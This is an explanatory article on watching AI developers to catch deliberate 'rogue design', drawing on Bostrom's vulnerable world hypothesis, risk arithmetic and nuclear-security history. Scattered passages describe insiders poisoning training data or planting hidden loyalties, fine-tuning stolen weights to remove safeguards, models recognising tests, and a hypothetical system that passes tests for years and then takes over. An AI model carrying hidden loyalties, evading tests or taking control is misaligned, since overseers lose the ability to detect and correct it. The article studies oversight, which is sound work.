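# Surveillance of AI developers to prevent rogue design

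## What rogue design is and how developers can be watched

Developer surveillance is the systematic collection of information about the conduct, communications, contacts, jobs or work records of people who build artificial intelligence. Companies and government agencies already monitor staff to protect secrets. Some AI safety researchers have a different purpose in mind. They fear that a small number of people could deliberately build a highly dangerous system, and they want someone to notice in time. They worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

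Surveillance of AI developers would aim to detect rogue design, which means knowingly building or altering an AI system to serve a harmful or forbidden purpose, against the rules or wishes of those entitled to decide. Who is entitled to decide depends on the builder. An engineer answers to an employer, a company's leaders answer to their board and the law, and a government is bound by the treaties it has signed. An army that openly and lawfully orders a lethal drone does not commit rogue design, however dangerous the drone.

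### Danger on purpose

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sorted the ways an AI system can become dangerous into a grid of eight cells, based on timing (before or after deployment) and cause. Three causes lie outside the system (deliberate acts, mistakes and the environment), and the fourth is the system's modification of itself. The examples below are his.

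| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | A programmer, tester or even janitor with access alters the software to make it unsafe | Designers give the system goals at odds with human values | People obtain a complete system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system develops goals of its own |
| After deployment | A hacker flips a sign in the system's objective, so that it tries to cause cancer instead of curing it | The system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips the one bit on which the system's friendliness depends | The system passes every test for years, then takes over |

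The "on purpose" column covers more than rogue design. Yampolskiy also included military robots, users who feed a system lies, and activists who help a system escape from a laboratory. He considered AI made malevolent on purpose the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because someone who intends harm can build in every fault found in the other columns. This is an argument about the worst case, not about how often anyone would try, and a common mistake could still do more damage over time than a rare crime. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used the taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification of causes.

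Most work on AI safety assumes that the developer means well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately using a system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm against that intent. Neither definition covers a model that does harm because its developer wanted it to. Shah and colleagues do not present their list of risks as exhaustive, so this omission is a limit of scope rather than an error.

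Rogue design also needs different remedies, because those for misuse and unintended goals don't restrain the developer. When a customer asks a finished model for help with a cyberattack, the developer can refuse the request, monitor the account or restrict access. When a model has picked up goals that nobody wanted, the developer can try to train them out. But a technique that makes models follow their training targets more faithfully works just as well for a developer whose targets are bad.

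Theft differs from rogue design because a thief copies what already exists. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. A judge dismissed the espionage charges but let the theft conviction stand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Theft can still enable rogue design. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model, and Shah and colleagues note that a little further training can often remove its safeguards.

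### Four kinds of rogue designer

*Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists eleven kinds of people and organizations that might want to create a malevolent AI. They include armies, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, and unethical AI safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding. For surveillance, their position matters more than their motive, because position determines who could notice the preparations and who could stop them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody is breaking an international ban on certain AI research. It considers three possible violators: a secret state project, an established company, and rogue academics or other groups with few resources. An employee acting alone could also break such a ban.

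The lone saboteur is an insider, someone with authorised access who could misuse it. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). The company sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that he had tampered with a project in June and July of that year because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated (TechNode, 2024).

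Tian, however, says that another intern was stopping colleagues' programs, and that he retaliated by stopping or freezing that intern's programs about five times in about ten days. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports this account and the first court ruling, which ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, took away his internship wages and treated the affair as a breach of contract. ByteDance has appealed. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网, 2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes a document in which people who were there at the time contradict him. They say the interference lasted four months and affected two projects, one of them a video generator of strategic importance to the company.

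An algorithm engineer surnamed Wang fared worse, receiving a prison sentence of five years and ten months for damaging a computer information system. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, calls this Beijing's first criminal case over sabotage of an AI model. As far as these reports show, neither man designed a model to do harm, so the cases are evidence about developers' access rather than about catastrophe. Tian's case also shows why good records matter, since two years later the parties still disagree about whether he interfered for ten days or four months.

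A company's leaders are harder to catch because the company's own watchers work for them. For instance, a chief executive might tell a trusted team to train a model to have a hidden loyalty, which is a concealed tendency to serve one person or group. Shah and colleagues point out that automation makes a bad actor less dependent on other people's help. It also leaves fewer people who could refuse or report such an order.

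Scher's example of a secret state project is a new Manhattan Project, named after the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It would aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would have expert security and perhaps data centres unknown to foreign inspectors. Its staff would be following orders, so the project would be rogue only in the sense that it broke an international agreement, and the country's own police would guard it.

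A small outside group has no employer to monitor it. Scher expects such groups to advance slowly or through a new method, if they advance at all. They would need little equipment at first. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to work out around half of the new algorithms in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is more than an ordinary household owns, but too little for any detection method that Scher knows of to find reliably. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a group testing its ideas at scale would need many more chips and be easier to detect.

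### How a frontier model is made, and what shows

Developers start work on a model by collecting text, images and other data, filtering it and removing duplicates. A saboteur could slip in examples that teach harmful behaviour, and a watcher could check who added which files. Proving that a particular dataset went into a finished model is harder, and the methods for doing so are not yet ready for use.

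Engineers also write the training code and try out new methods in small experiments, and this work leaves traces. Scher observes that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so an investigator often has a paper trail to follow. Scher also suggests that an AI system should screen all the code at high-risk organisations and report only possible violations, so that companies would not have to show their trade secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the screening takes place every time and that nobody has tricked the system.

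The main training run is the easiest stage to notice. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error. Outsiders may detect a data centre of that size, but they cannot tell from its size what the model is for. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller sets of examples to shape its behaviour. This takes far less computing power, and researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. Someone who wanted to corrupt a model would probably do it at this stage, where monitoring the hardware would reveal little and any evidence would be in the work records of a few people.

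A finished model is a file of weights. Access logs can show who opened or copied it, and Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access it alone. Testers can examine how the model behaves, but Scher cautions that models are increasingly aware of being tested, so the results can prompt an investigation but can't settle it. After release, customers and independent researchers can also try the model. Developers keep some models for internal use, however, and outsiders know very little about those.

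### People, organisations, chips and models

Surveillance of AI development can cover organisations, hardware and models as well as individuals. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce or check restrictions on research. Some are aimed at people, such as interviews, lie detectors and monitoring software on work computers. An organisation can also open its records to inspectors, or have several employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Other methods classify the workloads running on chips, or test models for gains in ability that nobody can explain. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had already compared watching hardware to monitoring fissile material under nuclear agreements in 2018.

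Only the methods aimed at people count as developer surveillance, but in practice they are hard to separate from the other methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the tracking of key researchers separately from the monitoring of their computers and research, but a researcher subject to either would feel watched. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let states interview researchers about their activities. Scher estimates that the field has thousands or tens of thousands of people. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that even chip monitoring can turn into surveillance of the public, but says it may not add much to the tools that authoritarian governments already have.

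Oversight is the broader practice of checking and correcting development, and it need not single anyone out. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for both oversight and surveillance. In one, boards would review AI projects in advance, much as university boards review medical and social research, and could restrict or ban the risky ones. In another, AI systems would search the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping for signs of secret AI projects. Surveillance appeals to people worried about rogue design mainly because a review board sees only what researchers choose to submit, and someone planning harm will leave the plan out of the application.

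An embedded auditor is an outside inspector stationed permanently inside an organisation, where they see both the work and the people doing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The inspectors are there to check the plant, but they can hardly avoid observing the staff.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for developer surveillance has five premises:

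1. A few people could cause a catastrophe by design.
2. Their preparations leave visible signs.
3. A watcher can tell those signs from ordinary work without too many false alarms.
4. Someone with authority acts in time.
5. The harm prevented outweighs the harm done by watching, including abuse by the watchers.

The argument depends on all five premises. If the first is false, there is no rogue design to prevent. If any of the next three is false, surveillance would not prevent it, and if the last is false, surveillance is not worth doing.

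How much a few people could do depends on how far AI systems replace human helpers. Shah and colleagues note that one person today can use a car as a weapon, and that one person in future may be able to use a fleet of them. But building a frontier model takes more money, chips and skilled staff than most groups have.

Writers still disagree about whether AI development would leave visible signs. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that several writers thought advanced AI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. Scher adds that as AI systems take over the research, there will be fewer people to watch, and copies of software are considerably harder to find than human experts.

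The number of false alarms, or innocent people flagged by a test or monitor, depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of offenders in the group. If one developer in 10,000 is a saboteur and a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent, it will flag about a hundred innocent people for every saboteur, even if it catches them all. The watcher also has to know what to look for. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw no clear way to define dangerous AI, and Yampolskiy thought that telling a malevolent system from a slightly more effective weapon was an important problem.

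Stopping rogue design in time requires someone with both the power and the will to act. Tian says he lost his access soon after the company discovered what he was doing. Cutting off access is simple enough when the suspect is an intern, but it is less obvious who would do it to a chief executive or a defence ministry. Yampolskiy argued in 2015 that very little could be done until the law made it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose. The charge against Wang, damaging a computer system, fits an employee who wrecks the company's model much better than a company that builds a harmful model of its own.

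The last premise requires weighing an uncertain catastrophe against costs that begin as soon as surveillance does. Scher warns that without safeguards, bad actors could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that sensitive information could leak. These costs can also make surveillance less effective. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an argument that people will sabotage a surveillance system that invades their privacy too much, and add that rules may fail if developers see them as a nuisance.

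## Bostrom's proposal to watch everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a case for surveillance as a protection against dangerous technologies in general. Most of his examples are nuclear or biological, but his argument is a broader version of the first premise, that a few people could cause a catastrophe by design. It leads him to imagine a system that would film nearly everyone on Earth.

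### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and black ones by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

Bostrom changes one fact of physics to show what a black ball might look like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret.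 If the government had banned nuclear physics, some of the students and lecturers who lost their places would have worked out why and told others. After a few cities had been destroyed, the authorities would have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and paid informants. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the pessimistic one society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

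The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Put more exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present state of the world, and he gives it three features:

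- States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- There is no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, for reasons that include ideology, revenge, delusion and curiosity. The threat of punishment would not deter them, and changing people's minds would not help much either. He suggests that halving the group might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because with some weapons a single remaining member would be enough.

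Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom argues that if an easy means of mass destruction became widely known, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing to use it. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device hung around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements, activities and surroundings. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take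 the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the other ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world population would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to around $140 per person per year. The system might save money by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. However, the $140 is an assumption about future prices, which Bostrom does not derive from the cost of equipment and staff.

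Bostrom says that whether the tags would work depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether a watcher can distinguish them from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. The second and third premises depend on similar conditions. A camera could easily pick out someone wiring up glass and metal, but a developer corrupting a training dataset looks like everyone else typing in the office. The tag would record what was on the screen, so encryption would not protect the developer, but someone or something would still have to understand the code.

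Bostrom also accepts that the watchers would make mistakes. He expects that after losing a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which is about the same ratio as in the earlier example of a monitor looking for saboteurs among developers. But no AI disaster has yet given the public such a reason, and Bostrom concedes that the political will may never appear for dangers without clear warnings. He mentions milder options, such as making only people on a watch list wear the tags or keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment.

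Bostrom's practical recommendations are more modest than the panopticon. He suggests starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely. The measures would include background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories, monitoring of scientists at work and better whistleblower systems. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines, which is somewhat like plans for controlling AI chips. He thinks screening job applicants could make a meaningful difference while a dangerous technique still requires rare skills and equipment. That protection might last a few years, until the technique became easy enough for outsiders to use.

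Competition between AI developers is a different problem. Bostrom notes that a leading developer might have to choose between launching a superintelligent system before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless rival. He groups this with other dangers in which powerful actors have an incentive to do harm. Domestic surveillance might not reduce such dangers and could increase them, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with strong control over their own populations. Preventing these dangers would take an international authority that can hold states to an agreement.

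### Earlier proposals to watch scientists

Other writers had already proposed watching researchers in particular. In the Wired magazine article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called on scientists to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. The United States' decision to abandon biological weapons encouraged him. He wanted to enforce the ban with inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, because companies were doing most of the work and the research had both commercial and military uses.

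Joy observed that verification becomes harder the more forbidden work resembles legitimate work. Nuclear weapons had been a simpler case, partly because inspectors could measure the radioactivity from a test. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and proposed new protection for companies' intellectual property in return for openness. He also proposed that scientists adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even at high personal cost, so colleagues would do part of the watching. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight would be a better response.

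In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) doubted that human regulators could keep up. He reasoned that small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage, while people were losing the ability to monitor technology themselves. He therefore proposed an AI system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

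When critics asked why such a system would not become a dictator, Goertzel answered that greed and corruption belong to human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue fixed goals has no reason to change them. He admitted that it might misinterpret those goals. He also assumed that a nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. But Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making the nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the same problems, according to *Nanny AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a proposal on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes having less general AI run the global surveillance state to avoid this difficulty.

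Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe less drastic plans. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research in dangerous areas and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty requiring states to regulate or even suspend a line of research once an expert body found a "reasonable level of concern". Carl Shulman suggested using AI systems as treaty inspectors that could examine everything, including state secrets, but could report only violations.

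Sotala and Yampolskiy support regulation in general, without deciding which form would work best. They call large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and think the public would be unlikely to accept it for the sake of AI risk alone. They add that if societies adopted it for other reasons, governments might be able to use it to police AI too. They warn that a single country's refusal to take part could defeat the effort.

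### How the risk grows with the number of people

Bostrom states the general principle behind the first premise in a note. When people each have some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one does it approaches certainty as their number grows.

Suppose that *n* people are each able to cause a disaster, that each has a probability *p* of trying in a given year, and that every attempt succeeds unless surveillance stops it. If surveillance stops a share *d* of the attempts, each person causes a disaster with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The chance that a given person causes none is 1 − *p*(1 − *d*), and the chance that nobody does is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The risk of at least one disaster is therefore:

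risk = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table shows the yearly risk when *p* is 1 in 10,000, a value chosen only for illustration.

| People able to cause a disaster | No surveillance | 90% of attempts stopped | 99% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | almost 100% | over 99.9% |

A group of 5,000 people would make about one attempt every two years, and stopping nine in ten makes a large difference. Ten million people would make about 1,000 attempts a year, and 100 would get through even if nine in ten were stopped. To bring the risk down to 5 per cent, surveillance could miss only about one attempt in 20,000. So imperfect monitoring can be worthwhile for a small profession but gives almost no protection once millions of people have the same power. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands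 of people work in AI research, which would put developers towards the top of the table, and only some of them could cause a catastrophe. If a dangerous model's weights became public, far more people might be able to cause one.

A risk of 5 per cent a year adds up to 39 per cent over ten years, the same as the risk in a single year without surveillance.

These results depend heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured. If *p* were one in a million, 5,000 unwatched people would create a yearly risk of only 0.5 per cent, which is the most that surveillance could remove.

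The formula also assumes that attempts and failures of surveillance are independent, but a corrupt official or a software fault could let everyone through at once. A system that stopped every attempt in nine years out of ten and none in the tenth would also stop 90 per cent of attempts on average, yet with ten million people the average yearly risk would be about 10 per cent, far below the near certainty in the table. Attempts can also be connected. Bostrom expects one attack to give other people the idea, and a team that follows its chief executive's orders behaves more like one person than like a hundred.

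The other assumption is that *p* stays the same regardless of how many people there are or how closely they are watched. Experts who have spent years in a field may be less inclined to misuse it than the millions who could copy them later. Surveillance could deter some people and anger others. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarian rule creates many of the people who want to destroy civilisation, and warns that expanded policing could radicalise more people even if officials mean well. If a system stopped 90 per cent of attempts but made people ten times as likely to try, the risk would not fall. Ćirković's main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so he offers a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is.

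Similar reasoning has produced some gloomy forecasts. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) modelled a world where thousands or millions of people could use biotechnology to end civilisation. Even with optimistic assumptions about psychology and society, he calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries. After 80 times that period, only one civilisation in a trillion trillion would be left. This is the same result as halving the number of civilisations 80 times, so the forecast depends on the danger staying constant throughout, with no improvement in defences.

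The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the number of dangerous people is rising. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs, computer hacking or other means. He also worries that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy, much as "bad cases make bad law". A flat trend would weaken the case for acting soon, but it would not refute Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns technologies that could still be invented.

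People with good intentions can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the common good and can each take some important step alone. If everyone follows their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. An AI developer who defies a ban out of conviction would fit this description, and a background check for malice would probably miss them.

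### Tyranny, misuse and mistaken guesses

Bostrom himself raises the danger of permanent tyranny. Despots could use total surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would prove it wrong. He points out that waiting for a black ball to appear could leave too little time, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry a risk even if nobody intended to activate it.

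Bostrom gives two replies. First, a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Second, even if the project did make tyranny more likely, protection from mass destruction might be worth that risk. The second reply depends on how likely a black ball is and how well the system would work, and Bostrom gives no figure for either. He says he offers no judgment about the overall balance.

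Officials could also misuse the system for their own ends, even without a change of regime. Bostrom would have both people and AI monitor the freedom officers. He also suggests that the system operate only with the permission of several independent parties and give each official only the information they need, with names and faces removed. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive the original only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

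Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that removing private details can work, because researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data. Requiring several parties to agree avoids this problem because it does not rely on anonymity, but it would fail if the parties colluded. Bostrom leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work in practice. He adds that even a well-run system might be copied elsewhere without the same democratic protections.

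Governments may also misjudge which inventions are dangerous. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that better communication networks could give a hostile AI more machines to attack, or make those machines more resilient. People similarly disagree about whether to delay advanced AI until researchers know how to make it safe, or to develop it while hardware is still weak enough to keep progress gradual. Bostrom answers that some cases are clear, such as research into using lasers to enrich uranium more cheaply. General surveillance would also reduce the need to predict dangers, since the authorities could respond once someone discovered one.

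Ćirković would prefer that researchers first map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, much as a good mechanic knows which parts of a car are likely to fail. This could narrow down who needs watching. His main reply to critics who consider the task too complex is that experts have often been wrong about what was impossible, though he concedes that this does not prove the map feasible.

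Bostrom's argument supports surveillance only to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Blowing up a city clearly qualifies, but training a more capable AI model does not, because people disagree about whether it is dangerous. A freedom officer watching an AI laboratory would therefore need a much more specific rule about when to step in.

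## Nuclear weapons scientists: spies, clearances and lie detectors

Nuclear weapons programmes have had to decide whom to watch, and when to step in, since the 1940s. During the Second World War, the American Manhattan Project employed many people who could have given away parts of the atomic bomb's design. The officers who watched these employees had wide powers and were shielded from public criticism by wartime secrecy. They were looking for spies, not rogue designers, so the comparison with AI is limited. But their record is a good test of the second and third premises, that preparations leave visible signs and that a watcher can tell those signs from ordinary work.

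### Watching the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted as much control over the scientists as he could get. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he first planned to run Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, as a military establishment with the scientists in uniform. He gave up that idea but kept many other controls. Before staff could handle secret information, they had to pass a background check and receive official permission, called a security clearance. Security officers also recruited informants among the workforce.

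Every worker, from scientists to builders, signed a pledge of silence, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum says security officials questioned the physicist Richard Feynman about coded puzzles in his letters and asked him to stop. The censorship was frustrating, but many veterans later argued that it had been essential.

Groves also insisted on compartmentalisation, under which people learn only what their own task requires. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Wellerstein presents a memo by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. Oppenheimer was trying to compromise between this policy and the free exchange of ideas that most of the scientists wanted. A scientist who understands only one component can give away secrets about only that component, but is also less able to notice a colleague's mistake.

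The Manhattan Project's official history, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, counts investigations into over 1,500 leaks of secret information, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* reports that one contractor in New York left a classified file at the train station. At least three Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos without arousing suspicion: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and a machinist, David Greenglass.

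The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* tells how the government discovered another Soviet source, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, removed him from classified work and put his Soviet controller under intense surveillance. Wartime agents could therefore recognize some signs of spying, but they missed the people who did the most damage.

### How codebreakers found Fuchs

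Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. When war broke out, Britain detained him as an enemy citizen, then released him. He received security clearance in 1941 to work on the British bomb project, according to the UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020), and offered the project's secrets to the Soviet Union later that year. From 1943 he worked on the Manhattan Project, where he helped develop many of the designs and equations behind the first bombs. He passed technical information to an American courier, Harry Gold, at meetings in New York and Santa Fe.

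After the war Fuchs took a prestigious post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* acknowledges that the British security service investigated him and reviewed the pre-war allegations of communist activity but found nothing incriminating. He continued spying after the investigation.

Codebreakers eventually exposed Fuchs. Britain and the United States had been working since 1943 to read secret Soviet messages, in a project called Venona, and careless Soviet security helped American codebreakers decipher many of them. Some of these messages described Gold's meetings with an agent codenamed REST. Investigators narrowed the suspects to two German-born physicists, Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, and by 1949 they had settled on Fuchs.

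MI5 then opened his mail and listened to his telephone calls from July 1949, and again found nothing incriminating. One reason may be that the interception began at least three months too late. In his signed confession, published by The National Archives as *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had last handed over information in February or March 1949.

The British could not use the decrypted messages in court without revealing that they could read them, so they needed a confession. William Skardon, a former police officer, spent several months gaining Fuchs's confidence. Fuchs's father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, which gave Skardon a pretext to talk about Fuchs's personal life. Fuchs denied spying when Skardon confronted him in December 1949, but confessed a month later. He pleaded guilty, and the court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

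MI5 had one sign of Fuchs's spying, his communist past, on file all along, but the decisive sign came from Soviet messages decrypted by the Venona project. A spy has to pass secrets to somebody, so investigators can also examine that person's messages and habits. An AI developer who corrupts a model need not contact anyone, so there might be no such messages to find. However, the corrupted data or code may stay in the company's systems, where investigators can examine it later, whereas Fuchs took information and left the bomb unchanged.

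### A spy who kept quiet and a director who lost his clearance

Hall had just turned 19 when he offered secrets to the Soviet Union in late 1944. Codebreakers identified him in 1949, according to The Nation. In 1951, the FBI questioned him and his courier, Saville Sax, who had been his roommate at Harvard. Unlike Fuchs, Hall admitted nothing, and he never faced charges. According to the Department of Energy, officials quietly dropped the matter because the government was unwilling to reveal Venona in open court and Hall had apparently stopped spying. The Los Angeles Times' *Theodore Hall; Gave Secrets to Soviets* (1999) reported that the public learned of the case only after the National Security Agency declassified the Venona messages in 1995 and 1996.

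In both cases the authorities knew who the spy was and had evidence they would not show a court, so the outcome depended on whether the suspect talked. This complicates the fourth premise, that someone with authority acts in time. An AI company could face the same problem if its evidence came from a secret monitoring method or included its trade secrets.

Oppenheimer received far more attention than either of them. Army and FBI agents followed him for years because of his ties to communists. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the nuclear programme, revoked his clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the decision rested on supposed character flaws, namely his association with progressive causes and his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb, and not on security violations or mishandled secrets. The Energy Secretary, Jennifer Granholm,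 vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after his death. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) describes a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations.

Fuchs and Oppenheimer had both associated with communists, as had many other physicists of their generation. Fuchs gave away bomb secrets, but nobody has shown that Oppenheimer did. Security officers who ignored such ties would miss Fuchs, but treating them as serious evidence would mean suspecting a large part of the laboratory. Oppenheimer's ties also gave his opponents a way to discredit him in an argument about weapons policy. AI developers disagree about policy too, and a reviewer could easily mistake strong views about safety, or about a government's plans, for evidence of disloyalty.

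### The Human Reliability Program

After the Fuchs case, the British government introduced more intrusive background checks, known as positive vetting, for people in atomic work. In the United States, the most sensitive nuclear jobs now also come under the Human Reliability Program, which vets people for as long as they hold the job.

The rules in the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* cover employees of the Department of Energy and its contractors who have access to the most closely guarded quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium, who work with, protect or transport nuclear explosives, or who know the weaknesses of the systems that protect shipments. Managers can nominate other jobs whose holders could seriously damage national security. But they must first check whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make this unnecessary, and introduce those controls if practicable.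 An AI company could likewise first reduce the number of people who can alter a model, then vet those who remain.

| Check | How often |
|---|---|
| Reviews by a supervisor, a physician, a manager and a security specialist | Before starting, then every year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Before starting, then at random at least once every 12 months |
| Interview with a psychologist | Before starting, then every year |
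| Standard psychological test | Before starting, then every third year |
| Counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a lie detector test | Only in designated jobs |

Employees must appear for an unannounced test within two hours, and may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before working on nuclear explosives. They must immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. They must also report anything they see or hear about that casts doubt on a certified colleague's reliability.

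The warning signs include deceitful behaviour, repeated financial irresponsibility, drug abuse, hostility to colleagues, moodiness, "unusual stress" and any unusual conduct suggesting that a person is unreliable. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must take them off the work at once. The removal is a precaution and is not in itself a reason to stop their pay. A worker who permanently loses certification can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, but must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge must resolve any doubt against the worker.

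Such a rule makes sense when one unreliable person could cause a nuclear detonation. But the programme deals mainly with impairment. Many of the signs would help a supervisor spot a colleague who is drinking heavily or close to a breakdown, but a disciplined spy might show none of them. Fuchs did his job well enough to win a senior post while passing on secrets. The duty to disclose treatment may also discourage some people from seeking it, which would leave their colleagues less safe.

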